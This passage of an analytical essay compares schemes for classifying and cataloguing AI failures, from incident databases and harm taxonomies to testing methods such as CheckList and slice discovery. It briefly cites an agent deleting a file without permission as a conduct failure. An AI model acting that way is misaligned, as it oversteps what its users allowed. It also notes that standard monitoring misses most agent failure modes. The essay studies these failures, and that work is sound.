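| At what stage did it arise? | Concept, design, development, testing, operation, decommissioning |

The stage matters because late corrections cost more. Scott and Yampolskiy repeat a common claim that fixing an error costs ten times as much at each stage as at the one before. If this were literally true, a mistake in the concept would cost 10,000 times as much to fix once the product was in operation, which is hard to believe as a general rule.

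Asking separate questions about a failure means the user doesn't have to choose between, for example, a design mistake and a physical injury when it involved both. The answers still depend heavily on judgement. Scott and Yampolskiy code one man's false arrest, which they attribute to a wrong identification by Apple's systems, as accidental and preventable with some difficulty. When a traffic camera in China mistook a driver scratching his face for one using a phone, they code the failure as negligent and preventable only with great difficulty. They distinguish negligent failures from accidental ones by whether someone could reasonably have foreseen them. But they don't explain why a wrong match in a shop was less foreseeable than one on a road, and they concede that such codes involve "an unavoidable degree of subjective variability".

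### Where a product goes wrong

Raji and colleagues built their classification from cases instead of adapting an older list. They started with more than 800 cases that journalists had helped collect, and kept 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which a product claimed to use AI or data and its failure had led to the reported harm. They tagged each case with an element or cause of the failure, and merged and regrouped the tags between tagging sessions. This produced ten categories in four groups. One group is impossible tasks, such as judging character from a face.

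| Group | Categories | One of their examples |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Conceptually impossible, practically impossible | Software that predicts crime from unreliable crime records |
| Engineering failures | Design, implementation, missing safety features | A smoke alarm that people could switch off by accident with a wave |
| Post-deployment failures | Poor robustness, deliberate attacks, unanticipated interactions | Police who ran face searches with unsuitable photographs |
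| Communication failures | Falsified or overstated capabilities, misrepresented capabilities | A start-up whose accountants reportedly did most of the work of its "AI" |

Their main example of a design failure is a search for cheats on English tests in Britain. In 2014 the BBC found that some international students had paid or persuaded others to take the tests for them. ETS, the company that ran the tests, then used voice recognition to look for impostors. It classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable, and the government began cancelling visas. Experts' estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. Raji and colleagues call this a design failure because the system prioritized catching cheats over protecting innocent people, but they acknowledge that they can't be sure anyone trained the model that way. If ETS had designed the system well but trained it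 on poor recordings, it would be an implementation failure.

Other cases fit more than one category even when the facts are clear. IBM promoted Watson as an aid to cancer treatment. It appears both under practically impossible tasks, because medical records were too fragmented to learn from, and under misrepresented capabilities. The first Epic sepsis model appears under implementation failures because its maker may have tested it too little. It would have fitted equally well under "poor robustness", because it performed worse at a new hospital than its maker had reported.

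This overlap barely weakens Raji and colleagues' argument that products fail in many ways and that policymakers too readily assume they work. It matters more for counting failures, because two analysts who agree about what happened will get different totals if one files the sepsis model under implementation and the other under robustness.

### What the failure looks like

Researchers can also classify failures by what an observer sees when a system fails. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) lists 11 kinds of deliberate attack and six kinds of unintended failure, in which a system produces "a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". Two of the six concern systems that pursue a badly stated goal. The other four are distributional shift, natural adversarial examples, common corruption (like blur or noise in a picture) and incomplete testing.

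The researchers, from Microsoft and Harvard, tried an early version on teams within Microsoft, 23 outside partners, standards bodies and governments. They noticed that developers and lawyers tended to treat machine-learning failures like familiar software attacks, such as data theft, so they rewrote the document to stress the differences. Microsoft then changed its development process to require engineers to write down the threats to a machine-learning system before releasing it. Few other schemes have affected people's work so directly, though this is the company's own account, and it concerns threats more than unintended failures.

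The four categories overlap a good deal. Suppose a car's camera misreads a road sign in fog. Fog is a common corruption. If the training images contained no fog, it is also a distributional shift, and if nobody drove the car in fog before it went on sale, the testing was incomplete. All three descriptions can be true because the first concerns the image, the second the training data and the third the testing.

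Siva Kumar and colleagues define a "natural adversarial example" as an input found by hard negative mining, which means searching for ordinary inputs that a model gets wrong. The picture of a squirrel that a classifier labelled a sea lion qualifies because researchers had gone looking for such pictures. Strictly, the same picture would belong in another category if a user had come across it by chance.

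### Causes, known and guessed

Outsiders rarely know the technical cause of an AI failure. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI systems, uses a classification scheme that makes this uncertainty explicit. In *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor describe the scheme, called GMF, as three linked lists: the system's goals (G), the methods its makers used (M), and the technical causes of its failure (F).

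An annotator starts with the goal, because news reports nearly always give it. She then checks which methods and causes other annotators inferred for earlier incidents with the same goal. Finally, she adds her own labels, marks each as "known" (nearly certain) or "potential" (more likely than not), and links it to a passage in the reports.

Their worked example is the arrest of a Palestinian man by Israeli police after Facebook translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The annotator listed translation as the system's goal and neural networks as its method, since one report mentioned that Facebook had moved to them. Another report mentioned that Arabic has many dialects and is hard to translate by machine. From this and similar incidents, the annotator inferred that the training data was limited and the examples were biased. These are sensible guesses, but nobody outside Facebook could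 check them.

In the first trial, researchers and engineers with PhD-level expertise annotated 41 incidents. They assigned an average of 3.78 causes to each incident and marked just over half of all their labels as only "potential". Annotating an incident took 20 to 30 minutes when it required new labels, and three to five minutes otherwise.

On the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, "generalization failure" is the most frequent known cause, with 68 incidents, and is listed as a potential cause of another 24. "Limited dataset" is the most frequent potential cause, with 26 incidents, but isn't among the five most frequent known causes. One would expect this if annotators can see that a system failed on unfamiliar input but can't see what data it was trained on. "Generalization failure" is also barely a cause, because it only restates that the system worked on some inputs and not on others,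 whereas "limited dataset" helps explain why.

Chanda and Banerjee (2022), in *Omission and commission errors underlying AI failures*, try to identify causes more closely with 28 more specific factors. They divide failures by whether the problem lies in the system's input, processing or output, and by whether people failed to do something they should have done or did something they shouldn't have. To keep the categories separate, an investigator considers processing only after ruling out the input, and output only after ruling out both.

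Chanda and Banerjee's own examples show how hard the rule is to follow. In Las Vegas, a driverless shuttle stopped for a reversing lorry but didn't sound its horn, and the lorry scraped it. They classify this as an omission in the input, because the designers hadn't prepared the shuttle for this situation. Yet one remedy they propose is to let it use the horn, and they define a missing action as a problem with the output. They also classify the case of the Chinese driver who scratched his face as an input problem, because the camera system missed crucial information in the picture, though one could equally say that the picture was fine and the processing was poor. They admit that their categories are not "airtight containers" and that the list probably isn't complete.

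### Harm and responsibility

People who write laws or compensate victims may care more about harm than causes. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which collects risks from many earlier lists, groups them into seven domains, ranging from discrimination to environmental damage. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page uses these domains to classify 988 incidents. About a quarter of them (253) fall under "lack of capability or robustness", the largest subdomain.

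That subdomain would cover most of the failures described so far, including the misread school bus, the sepsis alarm and the advice to walk to the car wash. It is so broad that an engineer learns very little from the grouping. The recogniser that works badly for some accents would probably go under "unequal performance across groups", in the discrimination domain. Its technical cause may be the same as that of a misread photograph, but it harms some groups more than others.

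The MIT scheme also records whether an AI or a human was the main cause. The database lists AI as the main cause of 699 incidents, humans as the main cause of 281, and neither for 8. AI counts as the cause when the risk arises from the system's own decisions or actions, and humans count as the cause when, for example, they chose poor training data. A wrong transcript from the two-city recogniser meets both conditions, so the split between AI and humans depends partly on how far back one traces each failure.

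Some schemes spread responsibility over more people. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists failures of human oversight separately from failures of the AI. The engineer Mary Cummings has adapted the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, in which harm occurs when holes in several layers of protection line up. Her layers are the oversight, design, maintenance and testing of AI. An investigator who uses her model looks for a weakness in every layer and doesn't have to pick one culprit. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, published in 2024, sorts harms in terms meant for the general public, because earlier schemes mostly served practitioners and governments.

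Classifying all these failures as misuse of computation would make the term too broad to distinguish a reckless buyer from a careful one. One could argue that the software in these cases never failed. On this view, the gun detector calculated a score from its parameters, and people misused the score when they treated it as a reason to call the police. The argument has some merit, because a score does no harm until somebody acts on it. But a woman who dictates a letter to a speech recogniser is using it as advertised. If her wrong transcript counts as misuse, so does nearly every other failure of a trained model.

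### What agents change

Most of these schemes assume that a system takes an input and returns an output. An agent works through many steps, so it can fail at more points. The 2026 study of faults in agent software covered the code around the model. Broader schemes also include the people and organisations that use the system.

Lin and Zhang (2025), in *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System*, divide AI systems into 11 layers, from hardware and power supply through models and data to the planning and coordination of agents. They emphasise that failures spread between layers. For example, a flipped bit in a chip's memory can corrupt a model's parameters and make it misclassify pictures it used to get right. An investigator who looked only at the layer where the error appeared would blame the model instead of the hardware.

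Pan and colleagues look for agent failures at four levels: single components, the agent's working loop, its conduct, and the wider network of agents and people. An agent that retries a failed step forever has a loop problem. One that deletes a file without permission has a conduct problem, even if every step ran smoothly. A serious incident may involve all four levels. Pan and colleagues intend this overlap, since they use the levels as places to look for problems rather than as exclusive categories.

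In one example researchers give, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No single part seems to have failed, so anyone using a scheme with one heading per failure would have to decide whether to blame the search, the model or the technician.

Pan and colleagues also count it as a failure of reasoning when an AI system reaches a correct answer by invalid reasoning, and as a success when the system notices that it lacks support for an answer and asks a person. By this standard, the models failed when they correctly recommended driving to the car wash but gave as their reason that walking burns calories. A scheme built from reports of harm would miss such cases because people don't report correct answers as harms.

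### One incident, four labels

This table shows how the Kenwood alert might be filed under four of the schemes, and what information could change the result.

| Scheme | Plausible label | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Scott and Yampolskiy | Physical and emotional harm to individuals; accidental or negligent; arose in testing or operation | Whether anyone could have foreseen the false alarm or the missed cancellation |
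| Raji and colleagues | Design failure, poor robustness or missing safety feature | How the company chose its alarm threshold and tested the system |
| Pittaras and McGregor | Known method: object detection; potential causes: generalization failure, limited dataset | What the training pictures contained |
| MIT domains, as in the AI Incident Database | Lack of capability or robustness | Whether the system raises more false alarms for Black students |

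Some classifications differ but don't conflict because they sort failures by different properties, such as effect or cause. For example, the same failure can hurt individuals and result from a limited dataset.

Others arise because the incident was a chain of events that began with the false alarm. Pittaras and McGregor's causes are all technical, so they concern the false alarm. Raji and colleagues also focus on the product, but they might classify the easily missed cancellation message under missing safety features. Scott and Yampolskiy's question about negligence applies to everyone in the chain, and the answer could be different for each of them. Avižienis and colleagues had already observed that a fault is the cause at which an investigator stops looking, and an investigator would stop at a different point under each of these schemes.

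The remaining differences come from missing facts. Nobody outside Omnilert knows what data the detector was trained on, so the entry for limited data can only be a guess.

### Would two people choose the same label?

The usual way to test this is to give the same incidents to two people who can't confer, and count how often they agree. But the plain percentage can mislead, because two people will sometimes agree by luck. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

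κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the two always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would produce.

The MIT labels show why the correction matters. Of the 988 incidents, 958 arose after the system's release, 22 before it and 8 at no clear time. If two people handed out these labels at random in the same proportions, they would agree about 94% of the time, nearly always on "after". On the question of intent, where the labels are 560 unintentional, 416 intentional and 12 other, they would agree about 50% of the time. Suppose that two real annotators agree on 95% of incidents for both questions. Then

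timing: κ = (0.95 − 0.941) / (1 − 0.941) ≈ 0.16

intent: κ = (0.95 − 0.499) / (1 − 0.499) ≈ 0.90

The same 95% would be good evidence that people can tell whether someone intended a failure, but poor evidence that they can tell when it arose.

Published agreement figures are hard to find for schemes that classify AI failures. Raji and colleagues describe how they tagged their cases but don't report a measure of agreement, and neither do Pittaras and McGregor or Scott and Yampolskiy. The 2024 taxonomy for the general public was tested with crowdsourced annotators, so its makers at least saw the problem. The database's MIT labels were assigned automatically. Software may well give the same label every time, but a person might still disagree with it.

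Two annotators are less likely to agree on every label when a scheme allows many labels per incident. If each of four causes independently has an 80% chance of appearing on both annotators' lists, the chance that all four appear on both is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

Pittaras and McGregor propose treating disagreement among annotators as information, because it probably means the incident is obscure. That may be true, but vague labels would also cause disagreement. Researchers could test which explanation is right by giving annotators incidents that have a full engineering report. If the annotators still disagreed, vague labels would be the cause.

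### Does a label suggest a remedy?

Siva Kumar and colleagues deliberately prescribe no technical remedies, because the right defence depends on the situation. Pan and colleagues try to prescribe some by adapting failure mode and effects analysis, a method in which engineers list each way a system can fail with its causes, warning signs and controls. For brittleness, the cause may be reliance on superficial cues, the warning sign is a large change in the answer after someone rephrases the question, and the controls include a fixed input format and a safe fallback. This is more useful than a label alone, though a fixed input format would not help a system interpret camera images taken in fog.

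The flooded road in San Antonio is a good test of these classifications, because Waymo's car may have misjudged the water or just responded to it wrongly. "Lack of capability or robustness" covers both possibilities, as does "poor robustness" in Raji and colleagues' scheme. Chanda and Banerjee's scheme can separate them, because it lists failing to take in important information and failing to stop on meeting an error condition as different factors. ISO 21448 can also separate them, with only two headings, insufficient performance and insufficient specification.

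But a person who files the incident from news reports can't tell which of those headings applies, and can safely use only the broad label. Any two people would probably agree on that label, but an engineer can't work out from it what to change.

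## Why is there no complete catalogue of AI failures?

Analysts can classify only the failures that somebody has noticed and recorded. A complete catalogue would also contain the rest, including failures on inputs that nobody has tried. For the courier model, a complete catalogue would say only that the prediction is too high for every parcel over 10 kg. That line is easy to write because the model has a single input and its predictions can be checked against the courier's price list in seconds. Speech recognisers, gun detectors and chatbots have far more possible inputs, and there is no equivalent list of correct outputs for them.

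### What belongs in the catalogue

Most trained models have no specification for individual outputs, so people have to decide case by case what counts as a failure. There was also no consensus definition of an AI "incident" as of July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). In June 2026, members of the US Congress introduced a bill, H.R. 9333, that would define ten related terms, including hazards, accidents, failure modes and adverse events. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026), who founded the AI Incident Database, expects a difficult political fight over the wording.

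The definition used greatly changes what a collection contains. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counts both incidents, in which AI did some harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could. Of 17 consecutive entries from 12 to 14 September 2026 in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, eight were hazards. One was a Chinese minister's warning about foreign spies. Two others seem to cover the same public agreement between heads of AI companies to slow down. None of the 17 was about a system that misread an ordinary input. This breadth may be useful to officials who want early warning, but it will not help an engineer who wants to know how image recognition fails.

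### 244 million street scenes

Suppose everyone agrees on what a failure is, and a team sets out to test a car's camera software on every kind of street scene. It describes a scene by 12 attributes, such as the weather, the light, the road surface and the nearest pedestrian's clothing, and allows five values for each. The number of combinations is

5¹² = 244,140,625

At one scene per second, the test would take nearly eight years. A thirteenth attribute would stretch that to almost 39.

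Testers can shorten the work by covering every pair of values instead of every full combination. Twelve attributes form 66 pairs, each with 25 combinations of values, for a total of 1,650. Each scene covers 66 of these, so a few dozen well-chosen scenes are enough. Those scenes would reveal a camera that fails whenever fog and a low sun occur together, but they could easily miss one that fails only when the road is also wet.

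Even a test of all 244 million combinations would be incomplete, because somebody has to choose the attributes first. A team testing a gun detector might list the light, the distance and the number of people, but would be very unlikely to list the angle at which a student holds a crisp packet. Two photographs can also match on all 12 attributes and still differ in thousands of other details, and a model may get one right and the other wrong. Language has even more possible inputs. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10⁸⁰ possible strings of 20 words, and although nearly all of them are gibberish, the rest are still too many to test.

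### What 3,000 clean trials show

Since nobody can try everything, testers take a sample. The calculation that called for 30,000 school-bus encounters also shows what a smaller sample can establish. If p is the chance of failure on each independent trial, the limit on p after 3,000 trials without a failure comes from

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001

A team that sees no failures in 3,000 trials can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. (For n trials without a failure, the upper limit is roughly 3/n.) A chatbot that passed this test and answers ten million questions a day could still fail about 10,000 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble actual use, which is risky, as the example of the two-city speech recogniser showed.

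Many rare failures are harder to catalogue than one common failure. For example, a system might have 1,000 different weaknesses, each of which causes a failure once in a million uses. Together they would cause one failure per 1,000 uses, so a test of 3,000 uses would find about three failures, almost certainly of three different kinds. If the developers fixed all three, 997 kinds would remain, and users would notice no difference.

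### Are half of all incidents silent?

Testers and users may also see a wrong output without realising it is wrong. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes a case in which Air Canada's chatbot told a bereaved passenger that he could claim a discounted fare after travelling, which the airline did not allow. The answer was fluent and nothing crashed, so there was nothing to trigger an alarm in the airline's software. A tribunal later held the airline liable.

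Bajaj collected 36 such incidents from court documents, regulators' files, company reports and the press, and reports that 53% were "silent", meaning that no monitoring alert fired and people found the problem through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. The evidence is weak, but if the figure held for AI failures in general, any catalogue built from companies' alerts would miss more than half of them.

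The 53% is 19 incidents out of 36. Even if these were a random sample of all incidents, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 37% to 68%. The sample is far from random, as Bajaj acknowledges, because minor failures seldom reach a court or a regulator. It isn't clear which way this biases the figure. The public record rarely includes failures that set off an alert and are over in ten minutes, which makes silent failures look more common than they are, but it also leaves out failures that nobody ever notices, which has the opposite effect.

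Five of the 19 silent incidents are evaluation failures, in which the measuring system is at fault. Bajaj treats these as silent by definition. Without them, 14 of 31 incidents (45%) are silent.

Bajaj also assigned the labels herself. A second engineer checked 20 incidents and agreed with her on all of them, but checked only the category of failure, not whether it was silent. Her scheme reserves "silent" for problems that come to light after weeks or months. In her largest category, 8 of the 13 incidents are labelled silent, yet the median time to detection is 72 hours. At least seven of the 13 were therefore detected within three days. Only five were not labelled silent, so at least two of the "silent" incidents were detected too soon to fit her definition.

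Bajaj offers 14 more incidents as support, because adding them leaves the share almost unchanged at 52%. But she composed these herself from patterns in company failures, so they aren't independent evidence. Also, one of her leading examples is the British Post Office's Horizon system, whose false accounts led to the prosecution of hundreds of people who ran post offices. Horizon was conventional accounting software with bugs, not a trained model.

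The difference between kinds of failure is still credible. None of the four infrastructure incidents, such as overloaded servers, was silent, because monitoring software readily detects a missing or late answer. It is much worse at detecting a wrong answer that arrives on time. This is consistent with what engineers know about trained models in general, but nobody has a sound estimate of the share of failures that are silent.

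### Causes that stay private, reports that go stale

When someone does notice a failure, the company that runs the system is usually best placed to find the cause, but it has reasons not to write it down. McGregor points out that a lawyer for someone harmed by a product would want to read a detailed, honest account of how it happened out in court. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial about social media addiction, with roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. Many companies collect user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes as such an account without using the word "harm".

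McGregor advises companies to gather incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' legal liability. This could make products safer, but the public would see only the improved product, and a competitor with the same weakness would learn nothing from the incidents. The laws that require companies to report incidents to authorities, such as the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, cover only the most serious or safety-critical cases.

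The systems also change while people are studying them. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84% to 51%. A catalogue of GPT-4's weaknesses made in March would have missed this one, and some of its entries might have been out of date by June.

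Public records often lag by much more than three months. The incidents that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026 include a wrongful arrest in Maryland from June 2021 and Google's failure to send urgent earthquake warnings to millions of people in Turkey in February 2023. Such entries still matter to the people affected and to historians, but an engineer can't rerun the 2021 software to find out what went wrong unless somebody kept a copy.

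### Four collections

Several organisations collect cases anyway. Two of the best-known collections depend mainly on press coverage, and two American ones depend mainly on reports required by law. NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, collects reports of crashes involving vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of problems with medical devices, some of which contain trained models.

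| Collection | How a case gets in | Size | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | People submit or search for press reports, and editors review them | Numbers up to at least 1836 | Failures that no journalist covered |
| OECD monitor | Software scans news articles | About 17,600 incidents and hazards in September 2026 | The same, plus technical detail |
| NHTSA crash reports | Companies must report | Thousands | Dangerous driving without a crash |
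| FDA device reports | Manufacturers and hospitals must report | Over two million a year, few of them about AI | Errors that nobody traces to the device |

The numbers for the first two are less reliable than they look. The figure of 1836 is the highest incident number on the AI Incident Database's *Large language model developers* page, which may not equal the number of incidents. The OECD's total fell to about 17,048 on a version of its page with entries two days newer. Our World in Data charts the AI Incident Database's yearly totals in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) and warns that even the totals for past years keep changing.

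The contents of the AI Incident Database depend partly on what its editors look for. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that AI-generated videos around Kosovo's 2026 election led him to search the local press for earlier cases. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added from May to July concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. In the previous three months, Atherton had searched news sources elsewhere in the Balkans for missed cases. Kosovo is very unlikely to account for a tenth of the world's AI incidents, so a similar search in almost any country would probably turn up cases that the database lacks.

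Many entries also have little to do with systems that fail. Three groups in the same batch, on scams, political influence and sexual imagery, account for 64 of the 148 incidents, and in most of these the software did what a dishonest user wanted. The batch also includes failures on ordinary inputs, such as a delivery robot that reportedly didn't detect the glass of a Chicago bus shelter, and a name-reading system that skipped graduates at an Arizona college ceremony. Each incident counts once, whatever its size. Discord's moderation software reportedly banned more than 8,000 users over harmless images, and this is one incident, as is the theft of a vet's fee from a couple who had lost their puppy.

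The OECD's monitor covers far more incidents, with far less human attention. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it relies on a commercial service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Software writes the summaries and decides which events are incidents. The OECD says in *AI Incidents* that incidents reported in the media are probably only a small subset of the total.

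Journalists also choose their subjects. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared English-language coverage in six countries and found that the press in different countries prioritised different AI risks. A fatal robotaxi crash makes the news everywhere, but a speech recogniser that gets one word in three wrong for a group of speakers makes the news only if a researcher publishes a study of it.

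The two official American systems avoid this problem but have others. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes in which automated driving or driver assistance was on within 30 seconds of the impact. The order doesn't cover a driverless car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anybody. Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep the written account of a crash confidential, and that account is the part of the report most likely to explain the crash.

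The FDA requires manufacturers to report a malfunction if it could cause death or serious injury if it happened again. Its definition of a malfunction includes failing to meet the device's performance specifications, so a miss within the stated error rate may not count as one. In *More than algorithms*, Lyell, Wang and colleagues (2023) searched the FDA's public database for reports about devices that use machine learning, and found 266 from 2015 to October 2021. Problems with the data that went into the device, such as poor images, contributed to 82% of them. That figure may reflect what hospital staff can see, because they notice a blurred scan more easily than a wrong answer about a clear one.

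### Reports are not rates

None of these collections records how often people used the systems without trouble. Roughly,

number of reports = uses × failure rate × share of failures reported

Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, writes that reports of AI incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to the AI Incident Database. Suppose that over one of those years the number of uses tripled, while the share of failures that people reported stayed the same. A 50% rise in reports would then mean that the failure rate had halved. If use had stayed flat and people had become twice as likely to report a failure, the same rise would mean that the failure rate had fallen by a quarter. The reports alone don't show whether either of these happened or whether the failure rate really rose by 50%.

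NHTSA's first release of crash data, in June 2022, shows how easily people can misread such counts. Teslas were involved in 273 of the 392 driver-assistance crashes reported over about ten months. But Tesla had unusually many cars with such systems on the road, and its cars sent crash data to the company automatically, while some other makers learned of crashes only when a customer complained. NHTSA warned that it had not adjusted the figures for the number of vehicles or the distance they drove.

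A perfect list of hazards would have a similar gap. Khlaaf says that attempts to list every harm machine-learning models might cause don't show how likely each harm is or how it applies to a particular system.

### Testing one ability at a time

Testers can look for failures without a complete catalogue by starting from the abilities a task requires. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) developed one such method, CheckList, in *Beyond Accuracy*. They applied it to tasks including sentiment analysis, in which a program decides whether a text such as a customer review is positive, negative or neutral.

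A tester using CheckList lists abilities such as understanding negation, recognising names and following the order of events. For each ability, she writes templates that a computer fills in to produce hundreds of sentences. For example, "I thought the {thing} would be {bad}, but it wasn't" can become a sentence about an awful plane or terrible food. None of these reviews is negative, but the 2020 versions of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's commercial sentiment-analysis systems got at least 90% of them wrong, although all three did well on standard tests. In a trial, people who used CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as people who didn't, and found almost three times as many failures, which the researchers call bugs.

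These tests need a right answer for every sentence, which the template supplies. A second kind doesn't need one, because the tester only makes a change that shouldn't matter and checks whether the output stays the same. If a speech recogniser transcribes the same word as "ship" in a quiet kitchen and "sheep" when the kettle is on, at least one transcript is wrong, and the tester can tell without knowing what the speaker said. This partly makes up for the missing specification.

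Tian, Pei and colleagues (2018) did this with driving software in *DeepTest*. They added artificial rain, fog and blur to road images and looked for large changes in a model's steering angle, since these effects don't change the shape of the road. They found thousands of suspicious cases in three models that had done well in a public contest.

The method can't find a mistake that a model makes both before and after the change, so a recogniser that always writes "sheep" passes the kettle test. Someone also has to decide which changes are harmless, and this depends on the task. For example, replacing "couch" with "lamp" in a question about moving house can reverse the right answer.

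### Finding the group behind the errors

Both kinds of test find only what the tester thought of checking. *Slice discovery* works in the other direction. It starts from errors a model has already made and looks for what they have in common. A slice is a subset of inputs with some shared feature, such as night scenes or speakers of one dialect. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. A second model converts each test input into a list of numbers, so that similar inputs get similar lists.
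2. Software searches these lists for groups of similar inputs on which the first model makes unusually many errors.
3. A person or a language model examines each group and proposes a description, such as "birds photographed at night".
4. The team collects new inputs that fit the description and measures the error rate on them.

A team that skips the last step, testing each description on new inputs, will probably mistake chance results for real weaknesses. Suppose a model gets 10% of all inputs wrong, with no pattern, and the software examines 1,000 groups of 50 inputs. Each group has about a 2.5% chance of containing ten or more errors, at least twice the expected five, so around 25 groups will look like serious weaknesses by chance. Someone can probably think of a plausible description for any of them. If the description is wrong, new inputs that fit it will have an error rate near 10%,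 the same as the model's overall rate.

To measure how well such tools work, researchers need models whose weaknesses they already know. In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) set up test cases containing 1,235 known weaknesses, called slices. Their tool correctly identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, but missed nearly two-thirds.

Newer versions rely more on language models. In *LADDER* (2025), Ghosh, Syed and colleagues had a language model compare captions or medical reports that matched a classifier's right and wrong answers, and suggest what distinguished them. The method outperformed earlier ones across six image collections and more than 200 classifiers. One collection pairs most land birds with land backgrounds and most water birds with water, so researchers already knew what a good tool should find. Success there is encouraging,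 but a weakness with a simple name that researchers have discussed for years is probably among the easier ones to find.

Standard monitoring does poorly even on known failures. Bajaj cites a 2026 study by Pandey, the engineer who also checked her labels. It covered seven ways in which AI agents fail in use, and no standard measure detected more than two of them. In one case, accuracy stayed between 86% and 88% over five rounds of testing while the variety of the system's outputs fell to less than a sixth of its original level. An automated tool can look much better if its makers test it on familiar material. Bajaj's own program sorted 49 of her 50 incidents into the right category, but she had used those same incidents to write its rules, and she describes the result as a check on consistency only.

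### Do aviation and medicine have complete catalogues?

Arguably, no industry has a complete list of its failures, and airlines became very safe without one. Bodies such as the US National Transportation Safety Board investigate each serious accident and publish their findings, and *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) credits shared records of this kind with much of the improvement. Pilots and other staff also voluntarily report mistakes and near misses to a NASA system, in return for some protection from penalties. NASA doesn't claim that these reports are complete, or that anyone can calculate rates from them.

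Medicine can detect rare drug reactions with even less complete reporting. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of adverse reactions went unreported. If ten million people take a drug and one in 10,000 develops the same unusual liver problem, there are 1,000 cases. At a 6% reporting rate, regulators would receive about 60 reports, enough to make them suspicious.

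This works for AI too, up to a point. Copies of a model share its weaknesses, so a few reports about one phone's speech recogniser can reveal a problem for millions of people. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) draws on other industries' systems to propose a mixture of mandatory, voluntary and public reports. A mixture like this would certainly catch more failures than press coverage does.

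AI failures are harder to catalogue than drug side effects because a chatbot may change several times a year, while a drug stays chemically the same for decades. They are also harder to notice. A patient with liver failure knows that something is wrong, but a doctor reading a fluent, false transcript does not. Aviation's records are valuable mainly because investigators find the causes of crashes, and Pittaras and McGregor note that AI has no comparable history of mandatory reports with analytical findings.

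ISO 21448, the standard for road-vehicle hazards that occur without a malfunction, allows for hazards that nobody has identified. It divides driving scenarios into four groups, according to whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. For example, a car meeting a horse is an unknown hazardous scenario until somebody thinks of it or it happens. Once the scenario is known, engineers can change the brake, the specification or the operating domain until the risk is acceptable. Under the standard, they use analysis and extensive driving to make the unknown hazardous group small enough, but they aren't expected to empty it.

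Nobody can count a group whose members are unknown, but there is a way to estimate how often they will turn up. I. J. Good (1953) published it in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If a record contains N failures, and n₁ kinds of failure appear in it exactly once, then

chance that the next failure is of a new kind ≈ n₁ / N

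If a company has recorded 200 failures, and 60 of them are the only example of their kind, it should expect about 30% of its next failures to be of a new kind. If a year later it has recorded 1,000 failures, and only 50 are the only example of their kind, the figure has fallen to 5%, and the company has good reason to think its list covers most of the failures that happen. The estimate doesn't measure how dangerous the missing kinds are. It also depends on people agreeing what a "kind" is, and on the system and its use staying the same.

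A driverless taxi that keeps to the same streets may come fairly close to meeting that last condition between software updates. An update can make a safe scenario hazardous again, as Waymo's did with school buses, and the company then has to treat part of its list as new. The condition hardly holds for a general-purpose chatbot, because its users keep asking new things. Its developers could record failures for years without seeing the share of new ones fall.
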